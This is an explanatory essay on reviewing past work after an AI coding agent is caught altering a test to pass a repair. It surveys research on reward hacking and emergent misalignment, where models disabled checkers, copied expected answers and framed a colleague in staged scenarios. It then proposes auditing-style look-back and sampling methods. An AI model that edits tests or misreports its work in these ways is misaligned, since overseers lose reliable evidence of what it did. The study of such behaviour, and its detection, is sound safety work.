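Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) found that models that learned to use loopholes in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. For example, they cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine human oversight. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes the experiment's design. Anthropic gave models information about loopholes, either in a prompt or through training on invented documents. It then trained them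 on real coding tasks from its own *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.

When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but the wider misconduct did not follow. This technique is called *inoculation prompting*. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules in general when it is trained to cheat against its instructions, but not when it is trained to cheat with permission.

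In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests until it cheated almost every time. They measured wider misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1, using automated audits and two staged scenarios. In one scenario, the model worked as a trading assistant and could expand its role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Five training runs without an inoculation prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

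Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model came to speak favourably of cheating and to approve of its own. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models without this preparation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55. The company therefore could not judge how far its agent's cheating extends by asking the agent what it thinks of cheating.

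The replication by Golechha and colleagues at AISI had less clear results. They trained four open models from two families. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but their wider misconduct was inconsistent. In one run, the smallest model framed a colleague in 65% of trials but averaged only 12.8% across six tests of misconduct. The largest model showed almost no increase in misconduct when it learned about the loopholes from its prompt. When the researchers varied the wording of the training prompts for one model, inoculation prompts produced the highest rates of misconduct on two of the tests, the reverse of Anthropic's result.

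That comparison used one training run for each wording. Jose and Stastny's used five for each condition, so theirs deserves more weight, though it also covers only one model. The wording of training prompts can clearly matter, but it may not have the same effect in every model.

### Does the method spread, or the willingness?

A model that cheats on several kinds of task may be broadly willing to cheat, or it may be repeating one trick wherever it works. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that helps distinguish the two. Models had to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and could cheat by rewriting the file that checked the answer. The researchers first trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from o4-mini, which had cheated in 1.2% of them without being asked to, and then used reinforcement learning. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating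 on more than 96% of the puzzles, almost always by disabling the check.

The researchers then gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from another benchmark. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that involved cheating rose from 3% before training to 38% after it for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for a related coding model. The models also cheated in a different way, by copying the expected answers from the tests into their programs. This suggests that they had learned something broader than how to disable a check.

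Honest behaviour also spread. When the researchers penalised cheating on the number puzzles during training, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on the other benchmark fell from 38% to as little as 15%. But all these tasks involved writing code, and Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether cheating would spread to other kinds of task.

*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that cheating can spread from one kind of task to another. The researchers trained models on short conversations in which an assistant gamed harmless tasks, many of which had nothing to do with programming. The models then gamed unfamiliar tasks, and some also became misaligned in other ways. This makes it more plausible that an agent could cheat on both repairs and summaries, but the models had learned from examples of both kinds of work, whereas the company has seen its agent cheat on only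 one.

### Why a deployed agent is different

The models in these experiments had practised cheating intensively. Jose and Stastny's model cheated in nearly 100% of attempts by the end of training, while the company found one case in 501 checks. Researchers often told the models about the loopholes or, as in *School of Reward Hacks*, trained them mostly on examples of cheating. Khalifa and colleagues' 1.2% is closer to the share a developer might include by accident, but their models were much smaller than the ones companies usually deploy as agents.

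Developers can also take precautions. Jose and Stastny note that the constitution Anthropic publishes and uses to train Claude includes inoculation prompting. A deployed model may therefore have learned to cheat on coding tasks without learning the wider misconduct. Other precautions may be less effective. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained a small open model to have a good character, but it still learned to cheat when they then rewarded it for cheating on coding tasks.

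The most important difference is that the experiments changed models by rewarding cheating during training, while the company's agent runs on fixed weights. Altering one test therefore did not make the agent more likely to falsify a summary the following week. If it has a general disposition to cheat, it had that disposition before the company first used it, and the altered test is only evidence of it.

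The experiments show that training on imperfect tests can produce a general disposition to cheat, which gives the company a reason not to rule one out in its own agent. But the company can't use them to estimate how likely its agent is to have one. The published results may also overstate how often cheating spreads from one kind of task to others, because researchers are more likely to publish a dramatic spread than a failure to find any.

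### Which old work to doubt first

The company can decide which other kinds of work to check by looking at what each has in common with the flagged repair. No study has directly compared all five shared features below, so their order is a judgement.

| Rank | Feature shared with the altered test | Old work to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same exploit | Repairs where the agent could edit the tests, starting with those from the same session |
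| 2 | Same scoring pressure | Work that had to reach an automatic score, such as a forecast with a target accuracy |
| 3 | Same difficulty or impossibility | Tasks where honest attempts kept failing, or where the tests contradicted the instructions |
| 4 | Same lack of checks | Work that the agent had reason to think nobody would read closely |
| 5 | Same subject | Other work on the same product or in the same programming language |

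The company should check for the same exploit first, because an agent that has found a loophole can easily use it again. Roth and colleagues let three models play ten word games in a row and remember the earlier ones. Once a model had opened the hidden solution, it almost always did so again. Different agents can also find the same loopholes, as several models did in CAISI's hacking tasks. If the company has used other agents on projects with editable tests, it should check their repairs too.

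Scoring pressure comes second because it can remain when the exploit changes. Khalifa and colleagues' models switched from disabling a check to copying its answers, but both were ways to pass a visible test. The pressure has to come from how the task works, since raising the stakes in words may do little. When Roth and colleagues told models that they would be replaced if they lost, the rate of cheating hardly changed, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less. However, *Propensity Inference* (2026) found that threats and conflicting goals in a model's surroundings increased unsanctioned behaviour, so the company should not ignore such pressure entirely.

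Difficulty is a less reliable guide, because its effect depends on how easy the shortcut was. A lack of checks matters only if the agent notices and responds to it, so it adds little for an opportunist but could be the most important feature for a strategic agent. If the company finds that the agent hid the altered test, it should move the lack of checks to the top of the list.

Subject comes last because cheating rates vary widely within one subject. GPT-5's 76% and 2.9% both came from programming tasks. The company can test whether this order holds for its own agent if it can rerun old tasks under changed conditions, as in model forensics.

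A data analysis in which the agent had to reach a target score shares the second feature with the altered test, and perhaps the third and fourth. A literature summary may share only the fourth, if nobody compared it with the papers. The company should therefore examine the analyses first, but checking a few dozen summaries early would help it find out whether the problem extends beyond code.

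## How far back the doubt should reach

The company now knows which kinds of work to examine first, but it also has to decide how far back the altered test gives it reason to doubt the agent's work. The thousand repairs go back many months, and in that time the company has changed the agent's model, its instructions and the files it may edit. The cheating could have begun with any of these changes.

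### Why age matters less for a model than for a person

People change over time and rarely leave a record of when. An employer that catches an accountant falsifying an invoice has more reason to suspect last month's invoices than those from ten years ago, because the accountant may have fallen into debt since then, or only recently noticed how weak the checks were. Suppose that dishonesty lasts once it starts, and that an accountant who is dishonest now has an 80% chance of having been dishonest a year earlier, with the same chance for each year before that. If the employer catches the accountant today, the chance that the dishonesty goes back at least five years is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

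A model version's weights stay the same throughout its use. If its working conditions also stay the same, so does its tendency to cheat, and a repair from last spring deserves as much suspicion as one from the day before the altered test. Suppose the company starts with the Beta(1, 99) belief used earlier and finds cheating in the first repair it checks. Its estimate of the chance of cheating in any other repair by that version, earlier or later, rises from 1% to about 2%. Even at a constant rate of cheating, the same version can fix a fault honestly in one attempt and alter the test in the next, because models normally generate text partly at random.

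The same reasoning applies to other copies of the model. If three teams in the company use the same version with the same tools and instructions, an altered test in one team's work is equally good evidence about the other two teams' repairs. Cheating that another customer finds is also relevant, but less so, because that customer's tools and instructions are probably different. By contrast, an employer who caught an accountant cheating would not normally suspect the accountant's colleagues unless they had helped.

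Agents that keep notes from one task to the next are more like people, because they can learn a trick and repeat it, as the models in Roth and colleagues' word games did. If the company's agent keeps a file of useful tricks, it may have discovered at repair 700 that it could edit the tests, and done so regularly from then on. The notes would have changed how it worked even though its weights stayed the same. The company should therefore save old copies of any such file, since the cheating could have become routine on the date of the relevant note.

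### Changes that break the link

A new model version is the most obvious reason to treat older work differently and a good place to look for a boundary, but the company has to check whether the cheating stops there. Developers often train successive versions on much of the same material and many of the same tasks, so a new version may inherit a habit from the old one. AISI measured similar cheating rates in three successive OpenAI models, but Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 responded very differently to a line about being tested.

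New instructions can matter just as much. Strict instructions almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on one set of impossible tasks, so a company could start or stop a lot of cheating by editing one paragraph of a prompt. New tools can create or remove opportunities to cheat, as when an agent first gets permission to edit test files. A new scoring method can make a trick useless, as CAISI's did by restoring the original tests before grading.

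Some of these changes are easy to miss. A developer can replace the model without renaming the product, or change instructions that customers never see. A company that recorded only the product name may not know which version made which repair, especially if two versions ran side by side for weeks during a gradual switch. It should ask the developer for the dates. If it can't get them, it should assume that the version it distrusts was in use from the earliest plausible date.

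If a version change is a reason not to doubt the old version's work, it is also a reason not to count the old version's good record in the new version's favor. In the earlier example, engineers found no cheating in 500 checks and then found the altered test. Suppose all 500 checks were of the old version's repairs, and the altered test was in the first of the new version's repairs to be checked. If the two versions have nothing in common, the company should judge the new one as if it had no record, which puts the probability that it is an opportunist at 95% instead of 0.1%. Even if the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the new version behaves exactly like the old one, the probability is still about 91%.

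### A procedure for the look-back

A *look-back* is a review of past outputs prompted by a later discovery. The procedure proposed below combines model forensics, auditing practice and the way courts have handled similar problems. It is not an established standard.

1. Identify the cause of the cheating as precisely as the evidence allows.
2. List the conditions the cheating needed, such as a particular version, permission or instruction.
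3. Find the earliest date on which all of those conditions held at the same time.
4. Check a random sample of outputs from each side of that date.
5. If the older sample contains cheating, go back to the previous change in conditions and sample again. Stop at the first block of work that is clean.

The date from step 3 is only a hypothesis, because the company may have misunderstood the cause or left out a condition. Engineers can test it by sampling outputs from before and after that date. If the date is right, they should find cheating after it and little or none before it. If they find none in either period, the date may be wrong, or the altered test may have been a rare event.

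A block counts as clean only if the engineers used a method that could detect the cheating, and checked enough of the block that they would probably have found cheating if it occurred at a worrying rate.

### The procedure applied to the thousand repairs

At the start of the example, the company has one altered test and 999 repairs that nobody has independently checked. Suppose the altered test was in repair 830 and the company had switched to a new model version after repair 600. Its records show three other conditions that might have mattered.

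| Condition | In place since | Did the cheating need it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company accepted any repair that passed its tests | Repair 1 | Yes |
| The instructions told the agent to continue until every test passed | Repair 251 | No, because it cheated about as often in reruns without this line |
| The agent could edit the test files | Repair 401 | Yes |
| The agent ran on the new version | Repair 601 | Unknown |

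The reruns let the company rule out the instruction as a cause. Without them, the engineers might have blamed it just because it was in the prompt when the cheating happened.

All the conditions for the cheating first held at repair 601 if it needed the new version, and at repair 401 if it didn't. If the developer still offers the old version, the company may be able to learn more by giving it the same task. Suppose the new version alters the test in 13 of 100 reruns and the old version does so in none of 100. The old version's rate on that task is then probably below 3%. Investigators can't run this kind of test on a person, because an accountant can't repeat a decision as the person they were five years ago. The reruns cover only one task, so the engineers still need to look at the old repairs.

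Suppose they check 60 random repairs from 401 to 600 and 60 from 601 to 1,000, leaving out repair 830. They find three tainted repairs in the newer group and none in the older one. The newer group's rate is about 5%, which suggests about 17 more cases among the new version's 339 unchecked repairs.

The result for the older group is reassuring, and the company can estimate how much. Suppose it had thought there was a 50% chance that the old version shared the habit and cheated at the same 5% rate, and that otherwise the old version cheated in 0.1% of tasks. The chance of sixty clean checks is about 5% if the old version shared the habit and 94% if it did not. The probability that it shared the habit therefore falls from 50% to about 5%, and the expected number of tainted repairs among the other 140 is about half of one. The company could reasonably place the boundary at repair 601.

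If the engineers had instead found two tainted repairs in the older group, they would know that the cheating did not depend on the new version. They would then extend the review back to repair 401 and sample the first 400. The agent could not edit tests during those 400 repairs, so they would expect to find none of the same cheating there. Any cheating they did find would have to be of another kind, such as a program that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Finding it would mean returning to the first step, because the problem would go beyond the agent's permission to edit tests.

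Engineers who stop at the first clean block may miss earlier cheating, because the conditions may have held, lapsed and then returned. If the company let the agent edit test files between repairs 100 and 160 while it moved its code to another server, the engineers would learn nothing about that period from a clean sample of repairs 401 to 600. They should search the records for every period in which the conditions held, including any before a clean block. Checking a few of the oldest repairs at random would also help, in case the records are incomplete.

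### How auditors treat earlier years

Auditors face a similar decision when they find that a client has committed fraud, because they may have approved the client's accounts for years. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) has revised ISA 240, its standard on fraud, for audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which reproduces the board's text, requires auditors to consider how a fraud affects audits of earlier periods, where relevant, unless the fraud is clearly inconsequential. If the fraud has caused a misstatement in the accounts, they must also reconsider whether they can rely on what managers told them and on evidence they already collected. For the software company, that would mean re-examining any earlier conclusion that depended on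 the agent's own summaries, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the repair.

The standard's guidance also states that "an instance of fraud is unlikely to be an isolated occurrence", because fraud involves an incentive or pressure to commit it, an apparent opportunity, or some way of justifying it. The guidance does not say so, but these conditions often last longer than one transaction. A manager under pressure to meet a profit target in March will probably be under similar pressure in June.

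The look-back procedure rests on similar reasoning. From one repair to the next, the company's agent was under pressure to pass the tests and had the opportunity to edit them. The auditing argument can therefore apply to an AI agent without assuming that the agent has the same character in every setting. But the argument also has a limit, because removing the pressure or the opportunity would make the cheating less likely to continue.

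The guidance adds that fraudulent reporting may start with small adjustments and grow under pressure, so an auditor going back through the accounts may find the earliest cases hardest to recognise. There is less reason to expect this pattern from a fixed model version, unless it keeps notes or the company gradually gave it harder work.

How far the doubt spreads also depends on who committed the fraud. Even a small fraud can be important if a senior manager was involved, because the manager's statements may be dishonest and the company's records may not be authentic. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to seniority is access. If the agent could alter only the test for its own repair, the company can still rely on most of the company's records. If the agent could also rewrite logs and the history of old files, the company has to ask whether its evidence of when the cheating happened is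 genuine.

#### Whether past honesty still counts

The board also removed the standard's references to auditors' past experience of managers' honesty and integrity. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) explains that these references were meant to caution auditors to set their preconceptions aside. Some commenters on the draft wanted the references restored for this reason. The board refused because it thought any mention of past beliefs could distract auditors from the current audit, which they should approach with "a fresh pair of eyes".

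Another sentence allowed auditors to accept records and documents as genuine unless they had reason to believe otherwise. The board removed this too. Accounting firms objected that the change might seem to expand auditors' duty to check whether documents were authentic. Regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from its general auditing standard as well, but the board left that for another project.

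If a good record came from independent checks, ignoring it completely would waste evidence. But an auditor who trusts a manager from experience is usually relying on years in which nobody noticed anything wrong, and those years are no better evidence than the company's months without a complaint.

ISA 240 leaves the auditor to decide how many earlier years to reopen. The auditor can base that decision on the facts of the case, and one who finds the cause can set a fairly accurate boundary. However, two competent auditors could choose different boundaries for the same fraud, and a client cannot predict which of its old accounts will be questioned. A long record also does not guarantee protection for an honest manager. These disadvantages are more acceptable in an audit than in a criminal trial, because considering an earlier year does not by itself punish anyone.

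The standard also requires auditors to compare managers' past accounting estimates with what later happened in every audit, even when they suspect nothing. A software company could similarly compare old repairs with new fault reports on a regular basis. If it later discovers cheating, it will already have some evidence about earlier periods.

### Two chemists in Massachusetts

Massachusetts courts had to decide how far to extend their doubts about two chemists at state drug laboratories, whose results had helped convict thousands of people. The courts set a different limit for each chemist.

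Annie Dookhan worked at the Hinton laboratory in Boston from 2003 to 2012. In June 2011 a supervisor discovered that someone had removed about 90 samples from the evidence locker without authorisation. The first inquiries covered only that incident. When the state police took over the laboratory in 2012, they asked for a wider investigation to make sure the misconduct went no further. Dookhan then admitted that for two to three years she had grouped samples that looked alike, tested a few of them and reported results for all of them, a practice called "dry labbing". She had also turned some negative samples positive.

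The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, considered what to do about the old cases in *Commonwealth v. Rakim D. Scott* (2014). Dookhan had helped test samples in more than 40,000 cases and said that she might not be able to identify the ones she had tested properly. If the court had required each defendant to prove that she had cheated in their case, almost none could have.

The court therefore created a *conclusive presumption*, which the other side cannot rebut. If Dookhan had signed the drug certificate as one of the two chemists who tested the sample, judges had to accept that serious government misconduct had occurred in that case. The rule did not apply when she had signed only as a notary, to confirm other chemists' signatures, because investigators had no evidence of misconduct in that role.

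Dookhan admitted to dry labbing from about 2008 or 2009, but the presumption has no starting date and covers certificates from her earliest years at the laboratory. The court had some reason to doubt that her confession was complete, because she had reported results much faster than her colleagues from as early as 2004.

The presumption did not automatically cancel a conviction. Defendants who had pleaded guilty still had to show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known about Dookhan's misconduct. In *Commonwealth v. Francis*, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2016) extended the presumption to people convicted at trial. In those cases, prosecutors had to show that the certificates had little or no influence on the jury (Justia, *Commonwealth v. Francis*).

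The court has also considered whether the tainted result came early enough to affect the defendant's plea. *Bridgeman vs. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017) describes an earlier case in which the defendant pleaded guilty before Dookhan signed the certificate. The court did not apply the presumption, because misconduct that came after the plea could not have influenced it. The software company can use the same reasoning for work that builds on the agent's repairs. If the company approved a product design before the agent delivered a tainted repair, the repair gives it no reason to reconsider that approval.

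By the time of *Bridgeman*, prosecutors had identified more than 20,000 people who had not asked for relief but might be entitled to it. The court refused to overturn all their convictions at once. It ordered prosecutors to drop the cases they could not or would not prosecute again, then notify the remaining defendants, who could challenge their convictions with a lawyer's help.

The presumption is certainly inaccurate about what Dookhan did. She tested at least some samples properly, and many of those she did not test must have contained the drugs she reported. The court accepted that inaccuracy to be fair to defendants, who had not caused the problem and could not reconstruct what happened. It also called the rule a special remedy for Dookhan's misconduct, so the rule is not a general principle for dishonest experts.

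If the agent might have altered the test in any repair between 601 and 1,000 and the records don't show which, the company could apply a similar presumption and treat all of them as suspect until somebody checks them. Customers would then not have to prove that a particular repair was faulty before the company looked at it. Suspicion would be a reason to check a repair, but would not settle whether to discard it.

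Such a rule depends on records that show who did what. A state task force had to go through about 3.5 million laboratory documents to find the cases in which Dookhan was one of the chemists. A company that stores the model version and permissions with each output could produce the equivalent list in minutes.

#### Why Resende's samples fell outside the rule

Admilson Resende pleaded guilty in January 2007 to selling cocaine. The laboratory had tested seven samples in his case. For three of them, Dookhan had loaded the prepared samples into a testing machine and started it, but other chemists had done the preliminary tests, interpreted its results and signed the certificates. Resende argued that the presumption should apply because Dookhan had admitted misconduct involving the same type of machine.

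In *Commonwealth vs. Admilson Resende* (2016), the court disagreed. Dookhan seemed to have cheated largely to appear more productive, and interfering with the machine would not have helped her because it ran at a fixed speed. A colleague testified that he did not see how anyone could manipulate the results without detection. The known machine-related misconduct dated from 2011, more than four years after the tests in Resende's case. The state Inspector General's office had also reviewed 3,930 quality-control results from 2005 to 2012 and found falsified ones only from four days in May 2011.

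Dookhan had signed the certificate for a fourth sample, so the presumption did apply to that one. Resende still lost, because the court concluded that he would probably have pleaded guilty even if he had known about her misconduct. Police had bought drugs from him five times, and pleading guilty had brought him a much lighter sentence than he risked at trial.

The court examined Dookhan's work on the machines in much the same way that the look-back procedure would examine the agent's work. It asked what conditions the misconduct required, whether they existed in an earlier period, and what a large review of records from that period had found. The company might take the same approach to repairs where the agent only ran the tests on an engineer's program and had no permission to change anything. But it should be cautious about relying on records alone, because a review of them can find only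 misconduct that left a trace.

#### Sonja Farak and the samples of other chemists

The signature on a certificate was a much poorer guide to which results to doubt in the case of Sonja Farak. She worked at the state laboratory in Amherst from 2004 to January 2013 and stole drugs from it for her own use. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Criminal* (2018), a digest that quotes the court's final ruling at length, reports that prosecutors agreed to dismiss about 8,000 cases in which she had signed the certificate. The remaining dispute was about samples that other chemists had tested.

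Each side proposed a different boundary. Defence lawyers wanted the court to dismiss every drug case whose samples the laboratory had tested during Farak's nearly nine years there. The district attorneys argued there was no evidence that she had compromised other chemists' results. The Attorney General proposed reviewing cases from June 2012 onward, because Farak had admitted that by that summer she was opening her colleagues' sealed evidence bags after testing.

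The court found that her interference had started earlier. By 2011 she was changing the laboratory's computer records to assign herself samples she wanted. She also altered the recorded weight of some samples before another chemist tested them, then restored the original figure before the police collected them. Her colleagues' signatures therefore did not show that she had left a sample alone.

The court dismissed all convictions that relied on tests at the laboratory from 1 January 2009 onward, whoever had signed the certificate. It also dismissed all methamphetamine cases from Farak's whole time there. The court treated the two periods differently because, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette, her misconduct until the end of 2008 was limited to stealing the laboratory's methamphetamine standards, known samples that chemists use for comparison. In 2009 she started stealing from samples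 that the police had submitted and tampering more widely.

A timeline from the Attorney General's investigation, in the Hampden County District Attorney's *Commonwealth V Cotto Hamden County DA Memo* (2017), puts the first theft from police samples in the last quarter of 2009. The court's boundary of January 1, 2009, therefore includes about nine months for which that timeline shows no such theft. A trial judge had found that the government vastly understated Farak's misconduct, so there was good reason not to rely on the latest date the government's evidence allowed.

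Two assistant attorneys general had also withheld evidence about Farak and misled a judge. Criminal Legal News' *Massachusetts Supreme Court Tosses Thousands of Drug Cases After Lab Tech Scandal* reports that the court considered full dismissal proper because of this cover-up. The outcome therefore reflects what the state owed the defendants more than how many tests were wrong.

Farak's case shows why the software company should not limit its doubt to the agent's own work. If the agent could edit shared test files, it could have weakened a test that engineers later used on their own programs. Those programs would deserve checking, even though the agent never touched them. As with the methamphetamine standards, if the agent damaged one shared test, the doubt should cover every repair that depended on it, but not repairs that relied only on other tests.

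### Athletes' earlier results

The World Anti-Doping Code, the rulebook that Olympic sports follow, applies much less far into the past. Under the edition in force until the end of 2026, an athlete who tests positive at a competition loses that result. The athlete also loses later results, from the day the sample was taken until a suspension begins, "unless fairness requires otherwise". Organisers can cancel the athlete's other results from the same event, such as earlier races at a championships, but this rule does not cover previous events.

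This rule is probably too lenient as an estimate of when the athlete was doping. Someone who tests positive in June may well have used the same drug in May, and the rivals who lost in May receive nothing. The rule can also be too harsh, because the athlete may have stopped doping before a later race. But athletes know which results are at risk, and nobody loses a medal merely because they probably doped on an earlier date.

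Anti-doping organisations can keep samples and retest them for up to ten years. If an old sample tests positive, the violation dates from the day the athlete gave it, and the athlete's results from then on risk disqualification. The World Anti-Doping Code therefore allows the starting date for disqualification to move back, but only when someone finds direct evidence from the earlier date.

That suits a sport in which people can start doping at any time and a wrongly cancelled medal is a serious injustice. It would work badly for a fixed model version. If the company reviewed only the work after the altered test, it would check repairs 831 to 1,000 and skip repairs 601 to 829, although the same weights had produced both groups under the same conditions. At the 5% rate from the sample, about 11 of the skipped repairs would be tainted.

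## Rechecking past outputs by sampling

Rechecking every old repair would show the full extent of the cheating, but it could take the company's engineers months. Auditors have the same problem with accounts that contain millions of entries. Their sampling standard, ISA 530, sets out what they may conclude from a sample. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates Britain's auditors, published the British edition, *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530*, in 2009. Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB, imposes the same requirements in the same words.

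When auditors find a fault in a sample, they must investigate its nature and cause and consider what it means for the rest of the audit. If the fault is a wrong amount, they must also *project* it, which means estimating how much error the unexamined entries contain, even if the entry they found is corrected.

Auditors and the company also need to know clearly what counts as a fault before the audit starts. Counting failed attempts to edit a test, or honest repairs that don't work, would inflate the estimate of successful cheating, although any broken program still needs fixing.

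### Why a random find can be projected and a tip cannot

In the look-back, the engineers left repair 830 out of their samples. Apart from that repair, the new version had made 399, and the engineers drew 60 of them at random. Each repair had a 60 in 399 chance of selection, about 15%, so each one in the sample stands for about 6.7 repairs in the group, including itself. The three tainted repairs in the sample therefore stand for about 20, which leaves about 17 still to find. In general,

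estimated number of tainted repairs = sum of (1 ÷ chance of selection), over the tainted repairs found

Nobody can do this calculation for repair 830. If the reviewer opened it because a customer had complained, its chance of selection is unknown and may have been close to 100%, in which case it represents no other repairs. The engineers should add it to the total as one known case, without multiplying it.

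Including a case found through a tip in a random sample can badly distort the result. If the company had started with repair 830, which it found through a complaint, and then checked nine random repairs, all clean, it might have reported one tainted repair in ten. It would then have expected about 100 in the whole record, even though the random checks had found none.

A tip is still useful, because it gives the engineers a trick to look for and a reason to revise their beliefs about the agent. If several tainted repairs share a feature, such as the project or the month, the engineers can also check every repair with that feature, as the FRC's guidance for auditors suggests. According to the guidance, faults that share a feature may also be intentional and a sign of fraud.

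Engineers have to choose the repairs at random. If they pick the ones that are easiest to test or that look odd, they no longer know each repair's chance of selection. They also need a complete list of repairs to draw from, preferably one that the agent could not edit.

Some of the sampled repairs may be impossible to check because the files have disappeared. Under ISA 530, if auditors can't examine an item by any suitable method, they count it as a fault. They may replace it only if the check doesn't apply to it, such as when a payment was properly cancelled. This rule is sensible for an agent that can delete files, because otherwise it could improve its results by deleting records.

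### When a fault is an anomaly

In ISA 530, an *anomaly* is a fault that is demonstrably not representative of the rest. Auditors may leave it out when they project the sample's faults onto all the items, but under the standard this should happen only in "extremely rare circumstances". Even if they have a plausible explanation for the fault, they must first do extra work to obtain a high degree of certainty that it does not affect the remaining items.

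The arithmetic of sampling supports this strictness. Suppose the engineers' 60 checks had found exactly one tainted repair. If only one of the 399 repairs was tainted, the chance of finding it was 15%. If six were tainted, the chance of finding exactly one was about 40%. Finding a single case is therefore nearly three times as probable if there are six as if there is only one, so the sample alone can't show that the case was a one-off.

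The company might be able to prove that the tainted repair was an anomaly if it could show that the cause was unique. For example, an engineer may have told the agent on one task that it could change anything, including the tests. The company would need a log of instructions, stored out of the agent's reach, to confirm that nobody had written anything similar on another task. It would also want reruns showing that the agent leaves the tests alone without that permission. Even then, the repair would count towards the total if nobody had corrected it, because the FRC's guidance adds uncorrected anomalies to the projected figure.

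The rule is fair to AI agents even though investigators have traced so much alarming behaviour to narrow causes, such as a confusing line in a prompt. A narrow cause can affect hundreds of outputs, so the engineers have to show that it affected only one.

### How many repairs to check

*Discovery sampling* means checking enough randomly chosen items that a given rate of fraud would probably show at least once. If the agent cheated on a share p of its repairs, one random repair is clean with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants this to be at most 5%, so that it has at least a 95% chance of seeing a case:

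(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For a cheating rate of 1%, this comes to 298.1, so the engineers need to check 299 repairs.

That assumes they recognise cheating whenever they see it. If they catch only 60% of the tainted repairs they examine, the chance that a random repair shows recognisable cheating is 0.6%, and the formula becomes

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.6p)

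They would then need 498 checks. If they stopped at 299, they would have a 17% chance of finding nothing even if the true rate were 1%.

| Rate of cheating to detect | Checks needed if engineers recognise every case | Checks needed if they recognise 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 2% | 149 | 249 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

Halving the rate that the company wants to detect roughly doubles the work. Before drawing the sample, it should therefore decide the highest rate it would accept, which auditors call the *tolerable rate*. For example, 1% may be acceptable for a web page's layout but not for software that controls a medical device.

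The number of checks needed depends little on the number of old repairs. A company with a million repairs would also need about 299 checks to detect a rate of 1%. With only 1,000 repairs, ten of them tainted, 258 checks would be enough, because each clean repair the engineers set aside raises the share of tainted ones among the rest. For very small groups, it is often simpler to check every repair.

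A larger sample makes up for occasional oversights, but it doesn't help if reviewers consistently miss a whole type of cheating. If the engineers look only for altered tests, they could check all 1,000 repairs and still miss every other type.

### What the result means

Suppose the engineers check 299 randomly chosen repairs. The upper limit in the table below is the highest cheating rate at which they would still have at least a 5% chance of finding the listed number of cases or fewer.

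| Tainted repairs found in 299 | Best simple estimate of the rate | Upper limit | Upper limit if engineers recognise 60% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% | 4.3% |

The estimates in the second column assume that the engineers recognise every case. When they find none, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks. The 60 clean repairs from the old version, for instance, rule out rates above about 5%.

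Even after 299 clean checks, seven or eight of the remaining 700 repairs could still be tainted. The company may reasonably accept that risk for ordinary work, but it should not tell a customer that all the old repairs are sound.

If the engineers find one tainted repair, they have to investigate its cause, as an auditor would, and they can no longer put the rate below 1%. If they continue sampling, the honest method is to add the new checks to the old ones rather than report only a fresh sample. The upper limit would return to 1% if they had found only that one case after 473 checks in total.

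Even this is slightly too lenient if the company extends the sample only because it disliked the first result. An agent that cheats in 1% of repairs would have a 5% chance of passing the first 299 checks, and about a 2.6% chance of showing one case in those 299 and none in the next 174. The total chance of wrongly passing it is about 7.6%, not 5%. The company can avoid this by setting the rules for a second sample before it sees the first, and by making the second sample slightly larger.

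If a sample turns up several cases, checking every remaining output may be better than sampling more. Three cases in 60 repairs is a rate of 5%, but the upper limit is about 12%, so the new version's 339 unchecked repairs could include more than 40 tainted ones. More sampling would make the estimate more precise, but the company already knows the rate is probably far above 1%. The FRC's guidance suggests that auditors who expect a lot of error may do better to examine everything. The company could well check all 339 repairs, starting with any that share a feature with the three tainted ones.

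### Sampling by stakes and similarity

A reviewer who checks a purely random sample may spend most of the time on repairs that hardly matter. Auditors often divide the items into groups, or *strata*, and check some more heavily than others. In the FRC's example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value, so the auditor examines a sample of those items and deals with the remaining 10% of the value separately.

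The company could separate out the highest-stakes repairs and check all of them. Suppose 50 old repairs affect payments or passwords. A sample of ten would help estimate how many are tainted, but it would leave 40 unexamined, and one hidden fault could cost more than all 50 checks.

The engineers can group the agent's other repairs by how similar they are to the one where it altered a test. They should sample more heavily from repairs where the agent could edit the tests than from those where it could not. They should still check some of the less suspicious repairs, because they may have misunderstood why the agent cheated.

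The engineers must project each group's result only to that group. Suppose they start afresh and check 100 of the new version's 399 repairs, along with 20 of the first 400, which the agent made before it could edit tests. They find five tainted repairs among the 100 and none among the 20. Projecting each group separately gives an estimate of about 20 tainted repairs in the newer group and none in the older one. Pooling the results would give a rate of 5 in 120, or about 33 tainted repairs among all 799. The pooled estimate is too high because the engineers sampled the suspicious group five times as heavily.
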